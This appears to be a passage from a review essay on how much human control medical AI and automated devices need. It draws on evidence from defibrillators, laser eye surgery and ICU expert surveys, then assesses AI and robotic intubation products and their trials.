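IMDRF and FDA both treat urgent decisions more strictly, partly because the user has little time to think. Urgency can therefore put a product in a high tier, but it also makes waiting for approval more dangerous.

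### A framework that matches oversight to risk

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, turn the argument into a procedure. An organisation first rates the AI's influence, meaning how much weight its output carries compared with other evidence. It then rates the consequence of a wrong decision, taking into account how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could detect the error in time. Together, the two ratings give a risk level, which determines the oversight:

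| Risk level | Ratings for influence and consequence | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both are high | Human-in-command |
| Medium-high | One is high and the other medium | Human-in-the-loop |
| Medium | Both are medium, or one is high and the other low | Human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop |
| Low-medium | One is medium and the other low | Human-on-the-loop |
| Low | Both are low | Human-on-the-loop |

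At medium risk, the organisation has to choose between the two arrangements.

The paper gives three examples. Software that recommends whether a bank should grant a loan has high influence and high consequences, so a loan officer makes the final decision. Software that predicts which students will fail has high influence but medium consequences, so teachers review its predictions before acting on them. Software that schedules hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequences, so it runs by itself while staff watch for problems.

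The top two levels differ less than their names suggest. Kandikatla and Radeljić use "human-in-command" both for primary authority over decisions and for power over deployment. Their example is a loan officer who approves or overrides individual recommendations, which is human-in-the-loop control, and can also suspend the software if it proves biased. They also say that credit approval typically requires human-in-the-loop review.

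The framework is circular when applied to intubation. If software recommends intubating a patient, the consequence is high, but the software's influence depends on what the doctor does. The influence is perhaps medium if she examines the patient and weighs the recommendation against her own findings, and high if she mostly relies on the software. A hospital therefore has to know how much independent checking takes place before it can use the framework to determine how much there should be. It could avoid this by rating the influence as if nobody reviewed the output, but then almost every product that recommends or performs an emergency intubation would be in the top category.

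The framework also doesn't account for how quickly a decision must be made. The paper acknowledges that review can delay urgent medical decisions, and says that oversight should be proportionate to risk. But it also says that a human should confirm, or have strict authority over, a self-driving car's manoeuvre to avoid a collision. A car that waits for confirmation may hit a child who steps into the road.

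### Defibrillators

Defibrillators are a good test of the second premise because they treat one of the most severe conditions in medicine. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies within minutes unless an electric shock restores a normal rhythm. If human control always reduced harm, a doctor should approve every shock.

By contrast, an implanted defibrillator sits under the patient's skin, reads the heart's rhythm through a wire and delivers a shock by itself. A cardiologist chooses the settings beforehand and can check the device's records later, but the device is fully autonomous at the moment of treatment, and nobody approves the shock or watches it happen. The patient may be asleep at home and will lose consciousness within seconds, so no approval step could work.

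*The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes two kinds of external defibrillator: automated devices, which advise a shock and wait for someone to deliver it, and fully automatic devices, which deliver it themselves. Most of the automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in stations and airports wait for someone to press a button. They look like human-in-the-loop systems, but the machine makes the medical judgment. The person pressing the button may be a passer-by who can check that nobody is touching the patient but cannot read a heart rhythm. Many of these devices follow fixed rules and might not count as AI, but they raise the same question about control.

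Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017), in *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, checked 1,114 AED recordings. The devices recognised 99% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the form with large waves, and advised against a shock in 98% of rhythms that did not need one. They advised 1,091 shocks, 44 of them wrongly. But in 59 cases the patient never received the advised shock. The operator failed to deliver it in 33 of these, someone removed the device in 17, and the operator switched it off in 8.

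The researchers attribute 72% of the errors to operators or the circumstances of use, and suggest that fully automatic devices might prevent most errors. This is plausible for the undelivered shocks, since 33 of the 59 were missed only because the operator didn't act. It is less clear for the rest. The researchers blame operators for 28 of the 44 wrong recommendations, but a fully automatic device would presumably have delivered those shocks anyway.

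In *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (2025), a study of 3,723 patients, each extra minute before the first shock was associated with a 6% lower chance of survival, relative to the chance a minute earlier. The first shock stopped the fibrillation in 93% of patients who received it within six minutes, but in only 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes. At 6% per minute, a ten-second wait for approval would reduce the chance of survival by only about 1%, so the greater danger is that approval never comes.

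Trained staff can also lose time when they take over from the machine. Berdowski, Schulten and colleagues (2010), in *Delaying a shock after takeover from the automated external defibrillator by paramedics*, studied 110 patients who still needed a shock when an ambulance crew replaced the AED with a manual defibrillator. In 68 of them, the shock came more than 20 seconds later than the AED would have given it. Survival was 52% when the shock was on time and 21% when it was more than 150 seconds late. The groups were small, and patients whose shocks came late may have been harder to treat. However, the longest delays were still linked to lower survival after adjustment for age and the state of the heart rhythm.

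Automation may not improve survival in every cardiac arrest. Chan, Krumholz and colleagues (2010), in *Automated External Defibrillators and Survival After In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 11,695 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital. According to the medical news site MDedge, 16.3% survived when staff used an AED and 19.3% when they did not. After adjustment, patients treated with an AED were 15% less likely to survive. Hospitals did not assign the devices at random, so other differences may have contributed.

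One likely reason is that staff have to stop chest compressions while the device reads the rhythm. Stewart, in *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital*, cites studies in which these pauses made shocks less effective. The device may still help a bystander who has no other way to read the rhythm, but it may not help a hospital team that can read it themselves. InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010) quotes the cardiologist Peter Thompson as saying that critical care areas with well-trained staff do not need AEDs. He contrasted them with outpatient areas and remote wards, which a resuscitation team may struggle to reach.

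In an early trial, trained ambulance technicians treated 116 patients with an automatic defibrillator and 158 with a standard one. *Automatic external defibrillators used by emergency medical technicians* (1987) reports that 28% of patients treated with the automatic device survived to leave hospital, which was not significantly different from the rate with the standard device. The comparison is imperfect because crews used the standard device on another 47 patients who should have had the automatic one.

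Newer devices may do better in hospitals because they can analyse the rhythm during chest compressions, so the 2010 hospital result may not apply to current equipment. In *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, a study of 285 patients outside hospital, such a device recognised 94.9% of rhythms that needed a shock and wrongly advised a shock in fewer than 1% of the others.

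### When the surgeon is present but too slow

There is often no clinician present when someone needs defibrillation outside hospital, while a specialist closely watching eye surgery may still be unable to react in time.

COCIR, a European trade association for medical technology, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021) that it may be safer to take the human out of the loop when an AI-based eye surgery robot moves too fast or too finely for a person to follow and correct. People would then oversee the robot continuously and review its results afterwards, for individual patients or whole groups. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on regulation, repeats the example and notes that computers can respond before a signal has passed from a person's eye to the brain and hands.

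COCIR represents manufacturers, who have an interest in fewer mandatory human checks, and its example is hypothetical. Laser surgery for short sight offers better evidence. The laser reshapes the front of the eye by permanently removing tissue in rapid pulses. The eye makes involuntary jumps that last only 10 to 20 milliseconds, according to the patent *Laser beam delivery and eye tracking system*, but a person needs roughly 200 milliseconds to react to something they see. An automatic eye-tracker can keep up with these jumps. *A novel scale for anxiety-related fixation instability during laser in situ keratomileusis* describes one that responds in as little as 2.5 milliseconds and checks the eye's position before it releases a pulse.

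*Active eye-tracking improves LASIK results* (2007) reports a small randomised trial in which one surgeon operated on 50 patients, with the tracker's automatic correction on for half of them and off for the rest. Three months later, patients treated with the tracker on had better vision, both with and without glasses, and less remaining astigmatism (blurring from an uneven curve of the eye). Results without the tracker were still fair, and 64% of those patients had 20/20 vision or better without glasses.

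The surgeon is still on the loop for the operation as a whole, although nobody can supervise individual pulses. In CRST Europe's *Laser Frequency With the Schwind Eye Tracker*, a surgeon describes starting the laser with a foot pedal and being able to stop it the same way. CRST Europe's *Active Rotational Eye Tracker Corrects for Intraoperative Rotation* describes a system that pauses by itself if the eye moves more than 1.5 millimetres from its original position.

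A robot that places a breathing tube could work similarly. It might adjust the tip many times a second, too often for an anaesthetist to approve each adjustment. She could still approve the start of the attempt and stop the robot if the patient's oxygen level fell.

### Why severity cannot settle the arrangement

Severity measures how much a mistake matters, but not whether a doctor or an AI makes fewer mistakes, or how much harm comes from waiting. Ventricular fibrillation and respiratory failure can both kill, but ventricular fibrillation may leave no time for a doctor's approval, while respiratory failure often leaves enough. At least six other factors affect the choice of how much human control to require.

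The right level of human control depends partly on how much time there is to decide. A doctor whose patient is slowly tiring can take several minutes to review a recommendation to intubate, but she doesn't have that long once the patient is paralysed. Hospitals can sometimes allow more time by getting approval earlier. For example, an anaesthetist could agree before the drugs are given that a robot may make two attempts, just as a cardiologist sets an implanted defibrillator before it is needed.

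Reversibility matters because it lets people correct an error after the machine has acted. If software sets the oxygen supply slightly too low, a nurse can turn it back up, but nobody can remove a sedative once it has been given. Reversibility helps only if the nurse is likely to notice the problem, because an oxygen setting that stays wrong all night may do permanent damage.

A hospital should compare the error rates of the AI, its clinicians and the two together on similar patients and under similar time pressure. Researchers have checked thousands of AED decisions against recorded heart rhythms, which gives people some reason to trust the device. They have no such reason to trust an untested intubation model, even if the patient has little time.

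The benefit of automation also depends on who else is available. If a paramedic with little experience of intubation is alone with a patient, a machine that places tubes moderately well might improve care. The same machine could make care worse in an operating theatre with an experienced anaesthetist. But the paramedic may be less able than the anaesthetist to rescue the patient if the machine fails, so the absence of an expert does not always favour automation.

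A low average error rate can hide frequent errors in unusual patients. *Automated external defibrillator*, a study of children whose hearts stopped outside hospital, found that the devices missed 9 of 85 rhythms that needed a shock (10.6%). These included only 2 of 73 cases of ordinary ventricular fibrillation, but 7 of 12 cases of two less common rhythms. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (Hulleman, Blom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 47-year-old man whose unusual rhythm led a defibrillator to shock him in error. Intubation software could have the same weakness with patients who have facial injuries or rare airway conditions. A clinician's review is more valuable in these cases, if the clinician knows which cases they are.

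**Values.** Software may accurately predict that a patient will die without a ventilator, but even a perfect prediction would not show whether the patient would want one.

### Comparing expected losses

A simple sum shows how several of these factors interact:

expected loss = remaining error rate × severity + harm from delay

The remaining error rate is the share of decisions that are still wrong after any human review. Severity is the harm from a wrong decision, measured on the same arbitrary scale as the harm from delay. All figures in this table are invented.

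| Decision | Arrangement | Remaining error rate | Severity | Harm from delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting oxygen | Automatic | 2% | 10 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Adjusting oxygen | Prior approval | 1% | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Deciding to intubate | Automatic | 10% | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Deciding to intubate | Prior approval | 6% | 100 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

Approval halves the error rate for oxygen adjustments, but automation still has the lower expected loss. Approval reduces the expected harm from errors by only 0.1 (1% × 10), while the delay adds 0.5. For the decision to intubate, approval reduces the expected harm from errors by 4 (4% × 100) and the delay again adds 0.5, so approval is better. In general, prior approval is worthwhile if the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the severity of an error, is greater than the harm from delay.

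The better level of control can change while the severity stays the same, although this example seems to support the common argument because approval is better for the more severe decision. If the patient arrives with almost no oxygen in reserve and the harm from delay rises to 5, the expected loss with approval becomes 11, which is worse than automation's 10. If a nurse at the bedside could approve oxygen changes almost instantly, the harm from delay might fall below 0.1, and approval would be better for those changes too.

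The quality of the review matters just as much. The 6% figure assumes that clinicians rarely override correct answers. In the earlier example, they did so more often, leaving error rates of 8.5% and 11.2%. Those rates would give an expected loss of 9, which is slightly better than automation, or 11.7, which is worse. The same calculation can be used for human-only control. A doctor who is wrong in 15% of cases without the software has an expected loss of 15, even with no delay, but an expert who is wrong in only 5% has a loss of 5 and would do better without it.

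Like the error formula, the sum treats all errors as equally bad, although failing to intubate a patient who cannot breathe is usually worse than intubating one who might have managed without a tube. It also uses averages, so a system could have a low expected loss overall and still be dangerous for children. A hospital with enough data could partly fix both problems by doing separate sums for each type of error and group of patients.

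Other omissions from the sum are harder to fix. A faulty update could cause the same error in hundreds of patients in one night, while the same number of human errors would probably be spread over months, giving staff more chances to learn from them. A nurse who has to approve 50 small oxygen changes during a shift has less time for other patients and may start approving everything. Over time, automation may erode the skills clinicians need when it fails. The sum also doesn't cover who is responsible for a mistake or whether the patient wanted the treatment.

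The harm from delay will often be the least reliable estimate because few studies measure it, so people could choose a figure that supports their existing view of automation. The calculation is probably best used to find out which assumption the answer depends on. In the intubation example, automation is the better choice only if the harm from delay exceeds 4, so the hospital should investigate whether waiting for a doctor's review could plausibly do that much harm.

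### What intensive care specialists preferred

For *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) asked people who build or might use these systems how much control they would give to AI. The researchers studied work in six intensive care units and identified six core tasks. They then surveyed 19 data scientists from universities and medical technology companies over three rounds. After each round, the data scientists saw the group's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own. The researchers also interviewed 25 doctors and 36 nurses.

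The data scientists chose between four levels. At level 1, AI cannot significantly improve on human performance. At level 2, AI helps, but the task always needs a human. At level 3, AI could do the task alone, but human input makes it more reliable. At level 4, AI does the task without human input, and people step in only to deal with problems. The experts also considered ethical and social concerns and said whether AI should be used for each task at all.

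| Task | Preferred level | Agreement in the final round | Share who thought AI should be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring patient data | 4 | 72.7% | 92% |
| Documenting clinical information | 3 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Analysing medical data | 3 | 100% | 92% |
| Prescribing medication or treatment | 2 | 90.1% | 92% |
| Diagnosing | 2 | 90.1% | 53% |
| Interacting with patients | 1 | 90.1% | 0% |

Some of these percentages are hard to reconcile with a panel of 19. The paper counts one expert as 9.1% and two as 18.2%, which would fit a panel of 11, though the 53% for diagnosis does fit 19. The method also encourages agreement, because experts who see they are in the minority may change their answers without being persuaded. The researchers submitted the paper in June 2023, so the answers predate much more capable AI. The answers are evidence of what specialists considered acceptable then, not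 of which arrangement is safest.

The preferences depend on more than severity. Monitoring got the highest level of automation even though a missed deterioration can kill an intensive care patient. One expert argued that patients would not die if the system sometimes failed, which seems too optimistic. Another argued more convincingly that people cannot watch so much data all the time. The clinicians also welcomed automatic monitoring, but only if it was reliable enough that they did not have to monitor the AI as well. One nurse said existing systems doubled the effort and left less time for patients.

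Clinicians and data scientists both wanted a person to make the final decision on prescribing. One doctor welcomed warnings about drug interactions but thought it would be too dangerous for a system to start a treatment by itself. The groups differed more over diagnosis. Nearly half of the data scientists thought AI should not be used for it, citing bias, lack of transparency and the importance of diagnosis to a doctor's identity. All the clinicians were willing to use it as long as they made the final decision. They worried more about software treating every patient the same way than about their own status.

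Bienefeld and colleagues combined the answers with earlier research in a flowchart that starts from reliability rather than severity. If the AI is nearly perfect and raises no ethical or social concerns, they recommend level 4. If it is less reliable but clinicians can interpret its output, they recommend level 2 or 3. If it is neither reliable nor interpretable and clinicians remain accountable, they recommend level 1 or no AI. They also allow level 2 or 3 when someone else takes responsibility, but making a manufacturer responsible would not help a doctor spot a wrong dose. The flowchart has no separate step for urgency.

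Both groups wanted to keep AI out of only one task, interacting with patients, even if the technology became good enough. Their reasons were empathy and the relationship between patients and staff, rather than the risk of a wrong answer. Intubation was not one of the six tasks, but it includes parts of several. Under these preferences, software could independently monitor a patient's breathing and suggest a treatment for a doctor to approve, but a person would talk to the family about whether the patient would have wanted a ventilator.

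## AI that predicts, guides or performs intubation

A prediction model is the least intrusive form of AI in intubation, because it only warns staff that a patient may soon need a tube. Other products label what the camera shows, check the tube's position, or help steer it through the throat. Developers have tried most of these on manikins or cadavers. The few patients who have taken part were mainly having planned surgery, with an anaesthetist ready to take over.

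### Predicting who will need a tube

A typical model estimates the probability that doctors will intubate a patient within a set period, using measurements such as oxygen saturation, breathing rate, blood test results and the amount of oxygen the patient is receiving. Researchers validate the model by comparing its predictions with what happened to patients whose data was not used to train it, preferably at another hospital.

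Studies often summarise a model's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient whom doctors intubated got a higher score from the model than a randomly chosen patient whom they did not intubate. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a model can have a high AUROC even if its percentages are twice as high as they should be.

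Liu and Duan (2024), in *Beware the self-fulfilling prophecy*, discuss their team's study comparing GPT-4 with doctors at predicting which of 71 patients on high-flow nasal oxygen would need intubation within 48 hours. GPT-4 had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.782 for specialists and 0.662 for non-specialists. The difference between GPT-4 and the specialists could easily be due to chance, but 71 patients are too few to show that the two are equally good. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

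A newer model might rank patients better, but researchers would still score it against what doctors did. Medical records show whether a doctor intubated a patient, but not whether the patient needed it. If one hospital intubates early and another keeps trying a tight oxygen mask, two identical patients could have opposite outcomes in the records. A model trained at the first hospital would then seem to raise false alarms at the second, even if it had learned the first hospital's practice perfectly. A high AUROC may therefore partly reflect how well the model imitates the local doctors.

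The problem gets worse once doctors can see the predictions. Liu and Duan imagine a patient with a predicted risk of 70%, whose doctors fear that waiting is dangerous and intubate immediately, so the prediction appears to have been right. Suppose that 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 70%, but only 50 of them would get worse without a tube. If doctors trust the model and intubate 70, the 70% prediction looks exactly right, and 20 needless intubations count as successes. A useful warning can also look like a false alarm if it prompts staff to treat a patient sooner and the patient avoids the tube.

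Liu and Duan also worry that later versions of the model would learn from these outcomes and predict even higher risks. That would happen only if the model were retrained on the new records, but the misleading accuracy figures would appear immediately. Liu and Duan propose that several specialists review the decisions afterwards and that hospitals publish the corrected data. This should catch clear mistakes, but the reviewers cannot know how an intubated patient would have done without the tube, and they may share the habits of the doctors they are reviewing.

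A prospective study could avoid part of the problem by running the model on current patients while hiding its scores from staff. Researchers could also count patients whose oxygen stayed dangerously low despite full treatment, whether or not anyone intubated them. These steps would measure accuracy more fairly, but they would not show that the scores help. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign which doctors or wards see the scores, then compare deaths, time on a ventilator and emergency intubations.

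A 48-hour forecast gives a doctor plenty of time to examine the patient and talk to the family, so human-in-the-loop control is practical here. The forecast is less useful for deciding whether to intubate tonight, because a doctor cannot determine that from a 70% risk over two days.

### Predicting a difficult airway

Other models estimate how difficult intubation will be. Khan and Karmakar (2023), in *Emerging Robotic Innovations and Artificial Intelligence in Endotracheal Intubation and Airway Management*, describe one by Hayasaka and colleagues that classifies photographs of patients' faces. It correctly identified 81.8% of difficult intubations (its sensitivity) and 83.3% of easy ones (its specificity). The review also gives an overall accuracy of 80.5%, which cannot come from the same test, because overall accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity.

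Even if the first two figures are right, only about one warning in five would be correct. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have difficult airways, the model would flag 41 of the 50 and miss nine. It would also wrongly flag 159 of the other 950.

The false warnings take up some preparation time, but missing the nine patients is more dangerous. Using the model alongside the anaesthetist's own examination therefore seems safer than letting it choose which patients she examines.

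### Labelling the vocal cords

Image guidance software uses a neural network trained on recorded intubations to find and mark airway structures on the live picture from a video laryngoscope. TruCorp sells such software for intubation training and says it highlights the tongue, the vocal cords and the epiglottis (the flap above the windpipe), among other structures. The networks need recordings of many different airways, and TrialX's *The DAnish VIdeo IntubaTION (DA-VITION) Study* describes a project to collect them from patients of all ages in and around Copenhagen.

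The best-tested product is larynGuide, which runs with a widely used video laryngoscope, the C-MAC. According to Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, it guides the operator with pictures and sounds and warns of dangerous handling. *AI-assisted videolaryngoscopy improves intubation success* (Kanapari, Lorenzoni and Gregori, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 35 experienced and 39 inexperienced participants each intubated simulated patients with easy and difficult airways, both with and without the software.

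First-pass success was 89% with larynGuide and 85% without it. The paper also reports this as 72% higher odds of success, which makes the benefit sound much larger than one failure avoided in 25 attempts. The software slowed people down, from a median of 23 seconds to 29. The extra six seconds could matter to a patient with less than a minute of oxygen in reserve, though they hardly matter to one with several minutes.

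Experienced participants seemed to benefit more than the group as a whole. This is surprising because the camera itself appeared to help beginners most in the DEVICE trial. The reason may be that people have to know how to handle the laryngoscope before they can use a label. The inexperienced group included students, nurses and paramedics, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI supported laryngoscopy and endotracheal intubation*.

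larynGuide has also been through a study in patients, *Artificial intelligence-assisted tracheal intubation in humans* (2026), but it guided nobody there. Qualified anaesthetists intubated adults before planned surgery while the software ran on a second screen that only the researchers could see. The anaesthetists checked each tube by sight and with a capnograph. This design protects patients from bad advice and shows how accurate the software is, but it cannot show whether the advice improves intubation.

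The researchers analysed 110 of the 132 patients they enrolled. The tube was in the right place in 108, and larynGuide detected this in 102 of them (94%). It wrongly reported a failed intubation in two and gave no result in four. In the other two patients, the first attempt put the tube in the gullet. The software detected one of these and missed the other.

Detecting a tube in the gullet is the most important thing such software could do, but two cases are far too few to show how well it does this. Detecting one of two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Skilled anaesthetists rarely misplace the tube this way, so a study that needed 50 misplaced tubes would have to enrol about 2,750 similar patients. About 900 critically ill patients would be enough at the rate found in INTUBE.

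Fogging and poor visibility also impaired the software. The same conditions would hinder an operator using that camera, so the software may be least reliable when the operator most needs it. A capnograph is a better independent check because it does not depend on the view.

### Checking the tube on an X-ray

A tube in the windpipe can still be too deep. The windpipe divides in two at a ridge called the carina, and a tube that goes past it may ventilate only one lung. Staff often take a chest X-ray to check the tube's distance from the carina.

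Khan and Karmakar describe software by Brown and colleagues that checks the position of a breathing tube on an image in stages. It first outlines the windpipe, then uses that outline to look for the carina and the tube. From their positions it works out where the tube's tip is, and it alerts intensive care doctors if the tip is outside a safe zone. Finding the windpipe first should reduce the chance of mistaking another line on the image for the breathing tube.

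Manufacturers have begun to build similar checks into X-ray machines. Yesil (2026), in *AI Checks ICU Feeding Tubes at Bedside*, reports that the FDA cleared GE HealthCare software that checks feeding tubes on a mobile X-ray unit without an internet connection. Accuracy with feeding tubes is not evidence of accuracy with breathing tubes, because breathing tubes belong in the windpipe rather than the stomach. Clearance also does not necessarily mean that anyone has shown a benefit to patients.

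An X-ray comes too late to be the first check for a tube in the gullet, because the patient could die while staff were taking it. The software is better suited to finding tubes that are slightly too deep or have moved. If it only flags suspicious images so that a doctor sees them sooner, and the doctor still looks at every image, a case it misses waits no longer than it would if images were read in order of arrival, unless other alerts push it down the queue. If staff stop looking at images that the software hasn't flagged, the arrangement becomes conditional autonomy.

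### Robots under remote control

In the first intubation robots, a person made every decision and the machine carried out the movements. The Kepler Intubation System, developed at McGill University in Montreal, is a robotic arm that holds a video laryngoscope. The operator moves the arm with a joystick while watching the video. McGill University's *Introducing the world's first intubation robot* (2011) reported that the anaesthetist Thomas Hemmerling had first used it on a patient that April.

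Hemmerling's team had a single operator perform 90 intubations on a manikin with a robot. All succeeded on the first attempt, in 41 to 51 seconds on average, depending on whether the operator could see the manikin and whether part of the process was automated. The team published results in patients in 2012. According to Khan and Karmakar, the robot took about 93 seconds and succeeded in 11 of 12 patients having planned surgery; the lens fogged up in the twelfth.

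With so few patients, the true success rate could be as low as about 62%. The time is acceptable for a patient with healthy lungs and plenty of oxygen, but some critically ill patients would run out of oxygen before the tube was in place. Gupta, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Bab Sak Robotic Intubation System (BRIS)*, point out that the robot still needed somebody to push the tube into the windpipe by hand, and that the tube does not always follow the path of the laryngoscope.

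*An original design of remote robot-assisted intubation system* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes a small robot meant to let a specialist intubate an emergency patient from far away. Someone at the scene puts the robot into the patient's mouth. Guided by a camera in the tube's tip, the specialist then uses a joystick to press down the tongue, aim the tube and drive it forward between two rollers.

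Researchers intubated ten pigs with the robot and ten with an ordinary laryngoscope. The robot succeeded on the first attempt in eight pigs and the laryngoscope in four. Overall, the robot succeeded in nine and the laryngoscope in six. With such small groups, both differences could be due to chance. The robot was slower, averaging 75 seconds compared with 53 for the laryngoscope.

The study also had a serious design flaw that a larger sample would not have fixed. Medical students who had done fewer than ten intubations used the laryngoscope, while an anaesthetist with eight years' experience steered the robot. The results therefore reflect the difference in operators' experience as much as the difference in devices. The comparison may be realistic for an ambulance crew without an expert, but it does not show that the robot makes anyone better at intubation.

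The "remote" anaesthetist sat behind a board, connected to the robot by cables, so the experiment could not show what happens if a wireless connection is slow or fails. The anaesthetist can normally stop the robot by releasing or reversing the joystick. If the connection failed halfway through intubation, the person beside the patient would have to take over, but the system is meant for places where that person cannot intubate. They would at least need to be good at ventilating through a mask.

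### Motors that push the tube where the operator points

Some newer devices combine AI guidance with a motor. The Divoscope, made by the Montreal company Divocco AI, looks much like an ordinary video laryngoscope. Its software draws a circle around the opening between the vocal cords, and a fixed crosshair shows where the tube will emerge. The operator lines up the crosshair with the circle and pushes a thumb joystick, which drives the tube forward through a channel in the blade.

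This addresses failures to insert the tube, which a better view did not reduce in the DEVICE trial. It also frees the operator's right hand to press on the neck or suction the throat.

*A novel AI-guided and motorized videolaryngoscope aiming to democratize endotracheal intubation* (2026) reports a test of the Divoscope on five cadavers. Three operators each intubated every cadaver twice, and all 30 attempts succeeded, with a median time of 14.3 seconds. The study had no comparison device, the manufacturer supplied the Divoscope for free, and two of the three operators already knew how to use it. The result is promising, but six intubations of the same cadaver are much weaker evidence than intubations of six different people. Testing on cadavers also leaves out the bleeding, vomiting and falling oxygen levels that can occur in living patients.

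BRIS, which Gupta and colleagues developed in India, gives the machine more to do. An assistant first threads the breathing tube over a bendable camera (a bronchoscope) and puts a mouthpiece with a second camera into the patient's mouth. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The operator starts a robotic arm, which moves through preset positions until it is close to the patient's face.
2. The operator takes over with a joystick and guides the bronchoscope through the mouthpiece and between the vocal cords.
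3. Software estimates the distance to the carina from the camera image and displays "Advance", "Maintain Position" or "Withdraw". An arrow points to the centre of the airway.
4. The bronchoscope stops about two centimetres above the carina, and a motor slides the tube along it until the tip appears on the camera.
5. The operator withdraws the bronchoscope.

The assistant keeps an emergency stop within reach throughout.

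AI also works behind the joystick. Four wires bend the tip of the bronchoscope, but friction and contact with the airway make its movement hard to predict. The researchers recorded about 62,000 small movements and trained a model on them:

predicted next tip movement = *f*(current position and speed, recent shape of the bronchoscope, motor forces)

The operator chooses where the tip should go, and fifty times a second the controller uses this model to calculate how hard to pull the wires to best match that choice. Nobody could approve those adjustments one by one, just as no surgeon approves each pulse of an eye laser.

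Gupta and colleagues call this a human-in-the-loop system. The label fits the displayed advice, but it fits the wires less well, because there a person gives the command and the AI carries it out. One passage also says the software "triggered controlled withdrawal" when the tip came too close to the carina, so it is unclear whether the machine ever pulled back by itself.

In 48 manikin trials, half of them with a restricted airway, the tube reached the windpipe every time. With only 48 trials, the true failure rate on such manikins could still be as high as about 6%. The paper counts all 48 as successes but reports that 98% of the tubes ended up within the range it calls clinically safe, so one was apparently outside it. In another 16 trials, switching off the visual guidance increased contact with the airway wall by 52%. The paper does not report how long an intubation took or how well the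 same operators did by hand, and a hospital would need to know both.

### Software that steers

REALITI is an automated endoscope that can steer its own tip. The operator holds it and can bend the tip with a joystick, as with an ordinary flexible scope. If the software recognises the entrance to the windpipe, the operator can switch to automatic mode, which turns the tip towards the centre of the opening. The operator is then on the loop for the steering and can return to manual control. The endoscope moves forward only when the operator pushes it.

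Khan and Karmakar report that in a manikin study the automatic mode reached the windpipe 5.5 seconds faster than manual steering, a difference they consider clinically irrelevant. The study did not test whether anyone could then slide a breathing tube over the endoscope, or compare the device with a standard laryngoscope. Another prototype, IntuBot, also finds the vocal cords by itself, but its developers had tested it only in a silicone airway at the time of the review.

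More recent evidence for automatic steering comes from bronchoscopy, a related procedure. *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that steers a bronchoscope deep into the lungs using live video and a scan taken beforehand. The robot reached every planned target in an artificial airway. In lungs removed from pigs, it still succeeded 80% of the time after the airway had branched eight times, and in a live pig it performed about as well as an expert.

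This route is longer and has many more branches than the path to the windpipe, so steering may not be the main obstacle to autonomous intubation. But the robot had a scan to follow, and an emergency patient may arrive with no scan and a throat full of blood. Simple physical tasks can also be difficult. In *Humanoids in Hospitals* (2025), a humanoid robot inserted a breathing tube, but holding the mouth open took a lot of force. In the pig experiment, a laboratory worker held the mouth open by hand.

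### A device that guides itself without AI

The device with the best results in non-experts has no camera, software or electronics. *A soft robotic device for rapid and self-guided intubation* (Haggerty, Cazzoli and colleagues, 2025) describes a soft tube whose shape directs it into the windpipe. The user slides a curved guide down the back of the throat until it stops at the gullet, which leaves an opening in the guide next to the entrance to the windpipe (Fernandez, 2025, *UCSB-designed soft robot intubation device could save lives*).

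The user then pushes an inflated tube through the guide. This tube grows from its tip by turning inside out, so its sides do not rub against the throat, and it carries the breathing tube inside it. The inflated tube is soft, so it can adapt to small differences in anatomy. Finally, the user inflates a cuff to seal the windpipe and removes the guide.

The developers call this autonomous guidance, which is accurate in the sense that nobody aims the tip. The user still controls the forward movement and can stop pushing at any time. A rule written only for AI would not cover the device, although it automates the steering more completely than the Divoscope does. If it went into the gullet, the user would have no image showing the mistake and would depend on the capnograph to detect it. UC Santa Barbara's page on the manufacturer, *Vine Medical*, mentions plans to add a camera.

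Highly trained users succeeded every time in a manikin and a cadaver, in under eight seconds on average. Haggerty and colleagues then gave ambulance and other prehospital staff five minutes of training and had them intubate cadavers with both the new device and a video laryngoscope:

| | Soft device | Video laryngoscope |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass success | 87% | 63% |
| Overall success | 96% | 92% |
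| Average number of attempts | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Average time for a successful intubation | 21 seconds | 44 seconds |

Nearly all users eventually succeeded with either device, so the main advantages were speed and fewer repeated attempts, which both matter in an emergency. The comparison was preliminary, and tests on cadavers cannot show whether the device injures living tissue or works when there is vomit in the airway.

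ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Clinical Evaluation of the Origin Intubation System*, a copy of a registry entry (NCT07189182), describes the next step, a Stanford University trial in patients of a device that grows from its tip in the same way. Stanford plans to enrol 15 adults having planned surgery, with no comparison group. The main outcome is how long intubation takes, and the study will also record first-pass success and complications.

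Copies of the entry give different start dates because they reproduce different versions of it. Decentrialz's copy, last updated in September 2025, gives 1 October 2025. Tundra Space and Syfrah (2025) reproduce the version updated in April 2026, which gives 1 September 2026 and a planned end a year later. Stanford had therefore postponed the trial by 11 months. Syfrah displays "Started Sep 2026", but the same page lists the trial as not yet recruiting and the date as an estimate, so the April version is not evidence that the trial has begun.

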